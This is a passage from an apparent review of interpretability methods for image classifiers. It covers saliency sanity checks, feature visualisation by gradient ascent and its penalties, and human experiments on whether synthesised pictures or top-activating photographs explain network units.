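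In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test. One version randomises the network's layers starting with the first, and averages each method's pictures over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that a method gains less from being noisy. Saliency maps did worse under this version, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. The largest gap between methods' scores shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18, so this kind of noise explains only a small part of the gap.

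Their other version measures the entropy of the histogram of a picture's values before and after randomising the whole network, instead of comparing the pictures directly. Higher entropy means a more complex picture. A faithful method's picture should become more complex, because a random network's output contains less information.

### Where the debate stands

Recent work still treats sensitivity to the weights as a basic requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies Adebayo and colleagues' layer-by-layer test as a routine check on a new image classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails such checks because it changes the rules of the backward pass.

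*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* extends the image-recovery theorem to several other methods that drop negative signals. It also shows that the weights don't have to be Gaussian, only equally likely to point in any direction. In a random VGG-16, weights drawn from a ring recovered the image about as well as Gaussian ones, while weights drawn uniformly between -1 and 1 did much worse, as the theory predicts.

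Two of its experiments also challenge the earlier explanations. Binder and colleagues had cited strong responses as the explanation, but using only the weakest 10% of the active responses in a high layer produced the same pictures as using only the strongest 10%. Sixt and colleagues' theory implies that no change to the last layers should matter. Randomising the weights in those layers had little effect, but deleting most of them changed the pictures a lot, because the few weights left no longer point in all directions as random weights do.

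On this view, the pictures show which parts of the image get through the network, not how important those parts are for a category. That would also explain the blurring results. Highlighted pixels feed many active units, so blurring them damages the prediction whether or not the picture is related to the category.

The paper proposes feeding such pictures back into the network to see whether its decision stays the same. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, decisions that stayed the same were correct more often than those that changed. The pictures are therefore useful for judging a whole decision, but they don't help with interpreting a single unit.

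### Repairing the backward pass

One type of repair keeps the backward rules unchanged and compares the categories' pictures afterwards. Gupta and Arora (2019) make a picture for every category and have the categories compete for each pixel, which helps existing methods pass the randomisation tests. Gu and colleagues similarly subtract one category's picture from another, but they start from signals that have already converged. That problem doesn't affect a competition between pictures made from plain gradients, because plain gradients don't converge.

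Satkiewicz and colleagues soften the masks and switches in the backward pass but keep negative signals. Nie and colleagues' argument implies that this method should pass the random-weights test. The V's keep both signs, so they still cancel on average, and random filters should give noise instead of a copy of the photograph. Satkiewicz and colleagues didn't test this directly, since none of their six measures involves randomising the weights.

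The softened pass predicted the effect of small changes to the image much better than gradients did. Following each signal for several steps gave an average error 2.8 to 5.5 times smaller, depending on the network. In a network with only convolutions, ReLU and max pooling, the method without softening is identical to the saliency map, so any improvement there must come from the softening.

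## Images synthesised without a reference image

Keeping negative signals or softening the masks can improve a backward pass, but the result still describes one photograph. Feature visualisation starts from random noise or a plain grey image instead of a photograph, and changes the pixels a little at a time until the unit being studied responds strongly.

### Gradient ascent on the pixels

Training normally adjusts a network's weights to suit the images. Feature visualisation, also known as activation maximisation, keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image:

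```
score     = unit's response - λ × penalty
new image = image + step size × gradient of the score
```

The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel should change to raise the score fastest. The penalty grows as the image becomes less acceptable in some way, such as having too much contrast, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The edge kernel from earlier, with (-1, 0, 1) in every row, shows how this works. Let 0 be mid-grey, so that negative pixels are darker, and let the penalty be the sum of the squared pixels. All the kernel's rows are the same, so it is enough to follow one row of the image. With λ and the step size both at 0.5, a row of random noise changes like this:

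| Step | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.4, -0.6, 0.2) | (0.4, -0.6, 0.2) |
| 1 | (-0.3, -0.3, 0.6) | (-0.1, -0.6, 0.7) |
| 2 | (-0.65, -0.15, 0.8) | (-0.6, -0.6, 1.2) |
| 3 | (-0.825, -0.075, 0.9) | (-1.1, -0.6, 1.7) |
| Eventually | (-1, 0, 1) | contrast grows without limit |

With the penalty, the noise halves at every step and the picture settles on the filter itself. Without it, the -0.6 in the middle never goes away, because the filter ignores that pixel and nothing else pushes it back towards grey. (The calculation uses the response before ReLU. The starting response is negative, so after ReLU the gradient would be 0 and the picture would never begin to change.)

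Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. After every step, they rescaled the pixel values so that the image's norm matched the average for the training images, instead of subtracting a penalty. They trained networks without convolutions on small images of handwritten digits or 12×12 patches of natural scenes.

In "Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network", Erhan et al. searched for the image that most activates each unit, starting from nine random images. Most of the nine searches arrived at roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer. This surprised them, because a deep unit's response could easily have many separate peaks. The searches no longer agreed when they enlarged the patches to 20×20 pixels, and they suggested that it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a high-layer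 unit in a network for large images.

Erhan and colleagues also tested how strongly each unit's finished image activated the other units. After adjusting for units that respond to nearly everything, they found that most images activated their own unit much more than the others. This is an important advantage over the deconvnet, although the evidence comes from small networks.

Simonyan and colleagues were the first to apply the method to an ImageNet classifier. They used the penalty from the example above, started from a plain image and added the average training photograph to the result. They maximised a category's score rather than its probability, because the probability of "goose" can rise just because the scores of the other categories fall.

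### Masks and switches that change at every step

In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi showed that the masks and switches recorded from a photograph largely determine the image a backward pass produces. They say activation maximisation avoids this problem because it doesn't start from a carefully chosen photograph and because it updates the masks and switches at every step, so they drift away from their initial values.

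InceptionV1's boundary detector, ReLU(L - R) + ReLU(R - L), is an example of this. A single backward pass with no photograph gave a blank picture. But if the starting noise has slightly more texture on the left, with L = 0.2 and R = 0.1, only the first ReLU term is active, so the gradient adds texture on the left and removes it on the right. Each step increases the difference and keeps the same term active, until the texture is all on the left.

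If the noise had started with more texture on the right, the picture would have ended up the other way round. Both results are correct, since the unit responds to either. The noise determines which variant appears, as a photograph would, but it has no layout to carry over into the finished picture.

This is a good answer to Mahendran and Vedaldi's objection, but the picture depends on the penalty as well as the weights, and in large networks the penalty matters a great deal.

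### Why unpenalised pictures are full of noise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, tried the method on InceptionV1 without penalties. The images filled with fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activated the units. After a very long run, some of what a unit genuinely detects tended to appear as well, but the patterns still dominated. They connected these patterns to adversarial examples, images with small, deliberate changes that fool a classifier.

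Olah and colleagues don't fully understand the cause, but they think the grid that strides and pooling leave in the gradient is an important part of it. A saliency map contains that grid only once, but gradient ascent adds a new gradient to the image at every step, so even a faint grid can build up if it stays in the same place. Olah and colleagues ran theirs for 2,560 steps.

An image synthesised without a penalty is the most direct evidence of what excites a unit, but it shows almost nothing about how the unit responds to photographs. Every practical version of the method therefore restricts the images it can produce.

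### What each penalty assumes

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain what these restrictions amount to. Maximising a response s minus a penalty R gives the same image as maximising this product:

```
exp(s - λR) = exp(s) × exp(-λR)
```

The second factor acts as a guess about how common each image is in the world. If R is the sum of squared pixels, the guess is that every pixel varies around grey in a bell curve, independently of its neighbours. Real photographs are nothing like that, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. A penalty on the squared differences between neighbours does take this into account:

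| Row of pixels | Appearance | Sum of squares | Squared differences between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 9, 0, 9) | fine stripes | 162 | 243 |
| (0, 0, 9, 9) | a sharp edge | 162 | 81 |
| (0, 3, 6, 9) | a gradual slope | 126 | 27 |

The first penalty can't distinguish stripes from an edge, which helps to explain why it does little to reduce noise. The second penalises the stripes three times as heavily as the edge, but it also penalises the edge three times as heavily as the slope, so it blurs real edges. Olah and colleagues report that penalties on fine detail generally have this drawback, including the common trick of blurring the image slightly at each step.

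*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such restrictions and got more recognisable pictures than earlier work had.

Another approach is to transform the image at random before each step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and changed its size by up to 5%. The image has to keep activating the unit after these changes, which a fine pattern can't do if it depends on lining up exactly with the network's strides. This assumes that whatever the unit detects is still the same thing after a small transformation. That is reasonable for an eye or a wheel, but if a unit does depend on exact alignment, the method would hide that.

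The standard method also adjusts the strengths of striped waves in a Fourier transform instead of adjusting pixels directly. The waves are scaled so that fine stripes don't build up faster than coarse ones. The method adjusts colours in a similar way, using the correlations between red, green and blue in the training photographs. So although it starts from noise, it uses some information from photographs, in the form of averages over the whole training set.

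The strongest restriction comes from a second network trained to generate realistic images. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) searched only among the images such a generator can produce, and the results looked almost real. Olah and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator. If every cow in the generator's training images stood on grass, it may draw grass under a cow even when the unit does not respond to grass.

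Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a scale from unpenalised noise to real photographs. Moving towards photographs makes the pictures more realistic, but it also brings back the coincidences that synthesis was mainly meant to avoid, such as the grass around a cow.

### Comparing visualisations with photographs inside the network

A synthesised picture of a cat is supposed to explain how the network recognises photographs of cats. If it does, the picture and the photographs should activate similar units throughout the network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in InceptionV1.

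They chose ten ImageNet categories at random and used Olah and colleagues' method to make ten pictures for each category's unit in the final layer. They chose the final layer because the purpose of its units is known. They then passed the pictures and ImageNet's validation photographs through the network and compared the responses in every layer, leaving out photographs that the network misclassified.

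Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks a layer's responses from weakest to strongest and checks how well the rankings for two images agree. Because some layers give similar responses to almost any image, they put the result on a scale:

```
similarity = (V - D) / (S - D)

S: average correlation between photographs of the same category
D: average correlation between photographs of different categories
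V: average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same category
```

For example, if S were 0.50, D 0.30 and V 0.32, the similarity would be 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. A similarity of 1 means that the network processes a cat visualisation as much like a cat photograph as it does another cat photograph. A similarity of 0 means that it processes the visualisation no more like a cat photograph than it does a photograph of an aeroplane.

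The similarity stayed near 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some rise there was to be expected, since the method had changed each picture until the final layer responded strongly. Two other similarity measures gave the same overall result.

Low similarity in the earliest layers wouldn't matter much, because a drawing of a cat can be good without the colours and textures of a photograph. But the low scores continue into middle layers that, according to Olah and colleagues, contain detectors for parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

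An ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain why the visualisations scored badly. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would do so by repeating the comparison with photographs from two other collections. One has the same categories as ImageNet, but standard networks are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on it. The other contains no ImageNet categories. In both, photographs of the same category were still much more alike inside the network than the visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

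One weakness of the test could make the visualisations look worse than they are. It appears to compare whole layers position by position (the largest has 802,816 responses). Synthesised pictures often repeat the same eye or patch of fur all over the image. Such a picture could activate the same channels as a photograph of a cat, but in different places, and get a low score. Comparing each channel's average response would show how much of the gap is due to position.

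Second, the scale exaggerates small differences in layers where S and D are close. Geirhos and colleagues left out only the layers where the gap was below 0.01.

A high score wouldn't prove that a visualisation is right, either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network trained on photographs in which cows always appear on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would score highly but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

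They also tested only the final layer of one kind of network. Researchers most want to trust pictures of units in the middle of a network, where nobody knows in advance what the picture should show.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs.

### What a maximum and a minimum reveal

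Better penalties might raise the similarity scores, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that even a perfect visualisation would show only the image that excites a unit most, and perhaps the one that excites it least.

Imagine a picture of a cat that fades in from plain grey, with x = 0 for the grey image and x = 1 for the full picture. One unit's response is x and another's is x multiplied by itself ten times:

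| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit, x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Second unit, x^10 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.107 | 0.349 | 1 |

Both units respond least to the grey image and most to the full picture, so their visualisations would be identical. But at x = 0.8 the first unit responds at 0.8 and the second at 0.107. The first is a general cat detector that also responds to faint cats, while the second responds only to images very close to the full picture.

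The theorems in *Don't trust your eyes* generalise this. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest responses and the images that produce them, and wants to predict its response to every other image. Always guessing the midpoint limits the error to half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of the unit, no other strategy can guarantee a smaller error.

The proof constructs two functions that agree at both extremes and disagree completely in between. On the range from 0 to 1, a pair like this would do:

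```
f1(x) = ReLU(2x - 1)          f1(0) = 0    f1(0.5) = 0    f1(1) = 1
f2(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - 2x)      f2(0) = 0    f2(0.5) = 1    f2(1) = 1
```

Any single guess of the unit's response at x = 0.5 must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two functions. Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help, because a very small network can compute either function. Knowing that its response never falls as x rises doesn't help either, because that is true of both.

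A second theorem shows that the extremes can't guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. At x = 0.8, the response is closer to the maximum for the first unit in the table and closer to the minimum for the second.

A unit's extremes would reveal its whole response if that response were constant or a straight line in a single variable, but responses in deep networks are neither. Showing several strongly activating images doesn't solve the problem, because two functions can share many peaks and still differ near all of them. For the same reason, Geirhos and colleagues expect the theorems to extend to a unit's top-activating photographs.

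### The case for feature visualisation

The theorems concern the worst case. They show that for nearly any unit there could be another with the same visualisation and very different behaviour, but they don't show that trained networks often contain such pairs. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this remains an open question, but point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could plausibly produce.

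The theorems also set a very demanding standard, because the guarantee has to cover every possible grid of pixels, including noise and half-faded images of cats, and the worst prediction decides the result. A researcher who wants to know whether a unit detects fur or wheels needs a much weaker guarantee. If the visualisation shows fur and the unit responds to furry animals in photographs, the visualisation is useful even though it doesn't show how quickly the response falls off. Real units also seem to be more predictable than the worst case, since people who have seen a unit's visualisations can guess better than chance which of two photographs activates it strongly.

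Simpler units may be more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues took 84 units in InceptionV1 whose interpretability to people had been measured in earlier experiments. They ran gradient ascent from photographs that activated each unit strongly and measured how sharply the direction of change turned between steps. Units whose first steps turned less were somewhat easier to interpret, with a correlation of -0.36 between turning and interpretability. How far the whole path strayed from a straight line showed no relationship with interpretability (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, but it fits their theory that simpler functions are easier to understand from their extremes.

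The similarity test is harder to dismiss than the theorems, because it used an ordinary trained network. It suggests that the pictures leave out much of what happens in the early and middle layers. This is a serious problem when they are used to explain a network's processing step by step, but less of one when they are used only to get a first idea of what a unit responds to.

Olah and colleagues write that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they advise checking the synthesised pictures against photographs from the dataset. In one of their examples, the picture synthesised for a unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then synthesised several pictures at once, adding a term to the score that favoured differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes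 and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to be responding mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and they included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

The spoon is good evidence because it separates two explanations that most photographs would not. A photograph of a dog's head fits both "dog's head" and "fur", but a spoon fits only an explanation based on texture. The synthesised pictures prompted the search for that distinction.

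Another unit produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars. No single picture could have shown all three, and a researcher who had seen only the cats would have misunderstood what the unit responds to.

Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using the pictures to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion about it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses them this way when comparing two methods of finding the direction in a layer's responses that corresponds to a concept, such as "boat" or "horse". The images synthesised for one method contained more of the usual background, such as water around the boats and grass around the horses. The paper notes that the images can be hard to interpret. However, a comparison between two sets made in the same way is easier to trust than a single picture, because the same penalties affect both.

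### Bringing the pictures closer to photographs

Newer methods try to make the pictures more natural without relying entirely on a generator. MACO, from 2023, adjusts only the phases of an image's Fourier transform, which carry most of its outlines, and fixes the amplitudes at values typical of photographs. This prevents fine noise from building up but still allows a wide range of shapes. However, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that MACO's pictures still show highly repetitive patterns in modern networks.

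*VITAL* adjusts a synthetic image until its responses in some of the network's layers have a similar distribution to those of real images, instead of maximising a response. The real images are either photographs of a category or the patches that activate a unit most. If a channel responds strongly in only a few places in real photographs, a synthetic image that repeats an eye many times no longer scores well.

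To compare two feature maps, the method matches their values by rank. Suppose that a real image gives the values 0, 27, 3 and 9 in one channel, and the synthetic image currently gives 5, 20, 1 and 8:

| Synthetic image now | 5 | 20 | 1 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real value of the same rank | 3 | 27 | 0 | 9 |
| Squared difference | 4 | 49 | 1 | 1 |

The average squared difference is 13.75, and gradient steps on the pixels reduce it. The order of the real values doesn't matter, so the method uses the strength of the responses but not their locations, whereas a deconvnet's switches record only locations.

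For units inside the network, matching every response would also copy irrelevant background, such as the grass that often appears around a bird's beak. *VITAL* therefore weights each response by its relevance to the chosen unit, which it calculates with layer-wise relevance propagation.

Görgün and colleagues' method takes about 40 seconds to make a picture of a category, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO. They show much cleaner pictures for convolutional networks and transformers, although all the methods they tried, including their own, had trouble with complex spatial arrangements. Their method also needs reference images again. These determine which responses count as normal, though they no longer fix the layout of the picture, and a poorly chosen set could mislead the viewer about the unit.

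Zhou, Luo and colleagues still aim for a strong response but do not look for a single best image. The most probable image under some assumption can be very different from a typical one. If every pixel varies independently around grey, the most probable image is plain grey, but nearly every image drawn at random is visible noise.

They look instead for a whole distribution of images. It must activate the feature to a chosen level on average and otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The solution has a simple form:

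```
new probability of an image = natural probability × exp(β × response) / Z
```

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β controls how strongly the feature matters. Here is an example with three kinds of image and β chosen so that each extra unit of response multiplies the weight by 10:

| Kind of image | Response | Natural probability | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.32 |
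| Weak match | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 × 10 = 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Strong match | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 × 100 = 1.00 | 0.36 |

Strong matches rise from 1% to 36% of the images, but weaker ones remain. A larger β would favour the strong matches more. An image that doesn't occur in nature has a natural probability of 0, which stays at 0 however strongly the image activates the feature.

Keeping only images above a cut-off, as someone choosing top-activating photographs does, changes the distribution of images more than necessary. Zhou, Luo and colleagues compared a cut-off with their own rule on an artificial problem where they knew the true distribution. At the highest average response they tested, the cut-off moved the distribution 0.62 from the original and their rule moved it 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1.

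For real images, EnergyDPS draws samples with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the method predicts the finished picture, passes it through the network under study and nudges the image in the direction that raises the feature's response.

They tested it on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a recent vision model. The features were not single channels but came from a sparse autoencoder variant, which breaks a layer's responses down into many features intended to have one meaning each. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model by adjusting its text prompt. These are the averages for 100 randomly chosen features:

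| Method | Feature's response | Image quality, QualiCLIP | Image quality, NRQM | Clarity rated by people, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

EnergyDPS activated the features about as strongly as MACO and produced clearer pictures. On NRQM it was barely ahead of DiffExplainer. The two quality scores are weak evidence about interpretation, because they measure how good an image looks, and a diffusion model makes good-looking images whatever the feature is. The ratings are more relevant, since they measured whether four images made for the same feature seemed to share a clear meaning, but only four people gave them, and raters could agree on a meaning that is wrong. A layer-by-layer comparison with photographs, like the one Geirhos and colleagues made, would test more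 directly whether the network processes these pictures the way it processes photographs.

EnergyDPS is also slower than ordinary gradient ascent and needs more memory. Zhou, Luo and colleagues warn that staying close to natural images can favour plausible-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model. If a feature responds to a fine grid that no photograph contains, EnergyDPS will tend to hide the grid, while the noisy pictures from gradient ascent without penalties may show it.

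## Whether people understand a unit better from photographs

A picture of what a unit responds to should help people predict what the unit will do, and researchers can test whether it does. In the most common test, a participant studies pictures that explain a unit, then sees two new photographs and picks the one that activates the unit more. Guessing is right 50% of the time. The test works for any kind of explanation, including the simplest, which is to show the photographs in a dataset that activate the unit most, called top-activating images.

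### Photographs against synthesised pictures

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people understand the channels of InceptionV1 better from photographs than from synthesised images. Each trial showed nine examples that strongly excited a channel and nine that excited it least, either photographs or images synthesised by gradient ascent. Between the two sets were two photographs from opposite ends of the channel's range of responses to ImageNet.

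Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as examples, 82% with synthesised pictures, and close to 50% with no examples. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the synthesised pictures.

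A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of examples:

| Examples | Photographs | Synthesised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Results were also similar for randomly chosen channels and for channels picked because their synthesised pictures were easy to interpret.

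Photographs have an advantage in this test because the two images participants choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit responds to natural images, so a good explanation should help them predict those responses. That is fair, but a right answer doesn't prove that the participant understood the unit. If a unit responds to fur and all its examples show dogs, someone who thinks it detects dogs' noses will still pick the right image when it shows a dog.

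### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

One way to test whether a channel responds to fur or to noses is to cover one of them in a photograph. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly excited an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies of each, covering a different 90×90-pixel square in each copy. In one copy the square reduced the channel's response as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the channel more. Synthesised pictures should help with this task if, as their supporters believed, such pictures show only what causes the response.

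The experiments involved 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. The workers were right 60% of the time with no examples and 66% to 68% with examples. Accuracy did not differ significantly between synthesised pictures, photographs, a mixture of both, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The two researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the workers.

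Simple rules that ignore the channel did almost as well. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hid less contrast. The examples therefore added only about four points to what a person could achieve by assuming that the main object matters.

Some of the difficulty came from pairs in which the two copies excited the channel to a similar degree, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. A few channels were also much easier than the rest, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that synthesised pictures isolate the cause of a response better than photographs do.

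### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

By 2023, vision networks had become much larger and more accurate. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) examined whether the networks' units had also become easier to understand. The study returned to the original two-choice task and tested 767 units from nine networks, including ConvNeXt, two kinds of transformer and networks trained on 400 million captioned images. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, and 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

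With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. A network's size, amount of training data and accuracy on ImageNet made no practical difference, and no network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine. People also did better with photographs than with synthesised pictures in every network where the study compared them.

The 80% accuracy depends on using extreme photographs in the question. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses. These still excite the unit strongly, although in a dataset of 1.3 million images about 13,000 others excite it more. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were synthesised pictures. The units that were easiest in the first version were not reliably easy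 in the harder one.

Participants could therefore recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly without knowing how it responds to images that activate it slightly less. This is a much bigger limitation than the gap between photographs and synthesised pictures, because most of the images a network processes are not among those that activate a given unit most strongly.

### Right answers by elimination

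Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the two-choice task. If the weakly activating examples all show corn and one of the two photographs in the question shows corn, a participant can pick the other without knowing what the unit detects.

To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking (the 25,000th of 50,000). These photographs reveal almost nothing about the unit, so accuracy should have fallen to 50%. It was 60.0% for a ResNet-50, with 62 participants, and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32, with 46. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. The transformer's score is about 26 points above its new baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

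Subtracting a baseline is a rough correction, but it shows that small differences between networks on this task mean little. Elimination may also have helped photographs do better in the earlier experiments, since people can rule out corn more easily when shown photographs of corn than when shown a synthesised pattern. Elimination can't fully explain the result, because photographs also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed only a single strongly activating image, which gave participants nothing to eliminate.

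### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. In one, participants click on the place in a new photograph where they think a feature is. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words.

The study covered six vision transformers. Two of them, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were ordinary classifiers trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections for general use, and were about the size of ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP were trained to match images with text. Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break each model's last layer into features. They chose 559 ImageNet photographs and tested the three features that mattered most to each model's prediction on each photograph.

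For each feature, participants saw a synthesised picture, nine top-activating photographs and nine heatmaps showing where in those photographs the feature responded. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The score for a click depends on a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the fraction of pixels with a weaker value than the clicked one, and m the fraction with a weaker value than the map's average:

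```
click above the average:   score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p - m) / (1 - m)
click below the average:   score = 0.5 - 0.5 × (m - p) / m
```

Suppose a feature responds mostly in one small area, so 80% of the pixels are below the average. A click on a pixel stronger than 95% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.875, and a click on a pixel stronger than only 40% scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks on this map would average only 0.35, and would average 0.5 if half the pixels were below the average. The score is therefore slightly too low for features like this one.

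The plausibility score uses a CLIP model to measure how well a description matches crops from the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19. The agreement score measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
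| ViT-B (labels) | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicks, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though it scored lowest on clicks and agreement, so confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether a feature makes sense.

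The result held up in several checks. Click scores fell with a different heatmap method, but ViT-B still ranked first. ViT-B also ranked above the four foundation models when six other models were used to score plausibility. When Colin and colleagues retrained the sparse autoencoders, between 50% and 84% of a model's features reappeared, and restricting the analysis to those features changed the click scores by at most 0.033.

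Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop features that are useful for the task but make little sense to people. A simpler explanation is that the features in a classifier's last layer may be easy to name just because that layer feeds directly into a decision between categories that people have named. Testing earlier layers would help distinguish these explanations.

### What readable features had in common

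Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which models had readable features, and neither did two other measures of performance. The best predictor was locality, meaning how far a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heatmap with n values, the formula is:

```
locality = (√n - sum of values / √(sum of squared values)) / (√n - 1)
```

A map with equal values everywhere scores 0, and a map with a single nonzero value scores 1. The 2×2 window from earlier, with 0 and 27 above 3 and 9, scores 2 - 39/28.6 = 0.64. Across the six models, locality correlated at 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. People can look at a definite part of each photograph when the response is concentrated, but when it is diffuse they have to guess what large areas of different photographs have in common.

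Readable features were also more common in models that judge similarity between broad categories as people do, for example whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass. The correlations were about 0.85 on one dataset, but weaker and not significant on another. Agreement with people about fine distinctions, such as between butterfly species, showed no such correlation.

These correlations come from only six models. Colin and colleagues compared 11 properties of the models with three measures of readability, so one or two of the 33 correlations would probably look significant by chance. Locality is more convincing than the rest because it predicted all three measures. DINOv3 also fits the pattern, since its training encourages local features and people located its features much better than DINOv2's.

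In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's response was and how well people did. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2023 study compared individual units and its participants only had to choose between whole photographs, which doesn't require knowing where the unit responds.

### What top-activating photographs leave out

Photographs have done at least as well as synthesised pictures in these experiments, but they have their own weaknesses as evidence.

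One problem with these photographs, which also affected the 2013 deconvnet figures, is that they show only the top of a unit's range. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) saw the effect in a small survey about two sparse-autoencoder features, reported in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Most of the 16 participants correctly named "branches" and "water" from the photographs. They found it harder to predict how strongly each feature would respond to new images, with average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63 between predicted and true responses.

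Top-activating images also depend on the dataset. For example, one InceptionV1 unit seems to respond to the texture of fur, but people could have mistaken it for a detector of dogs' heads if the dataset had not included the photograph of a spoon.

Even a huge dataset doesn't solve the third problem, that some features tend to appear together, like cows and grass. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers, whose top photographs would probably also contain beaks, claws and blue sky or leaves. Marking the important part of each photograph helps only if the other features are outside that part. This may be why the blurred photographs in the 2021 experiment were no more useful than ordinary ones, since a large patch of a bird can contain both feathers and a beak.

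### Tests for a description

People usually summarise a unit's top-activating images in a word or two, such as "dogs" or "water". The most common check is to ask other people whether the word fits those same images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this check can't detect a description that is too general. "Animal" fits every photograph of a dog, so it gets a perfect score for a unit that responds only to dogs.

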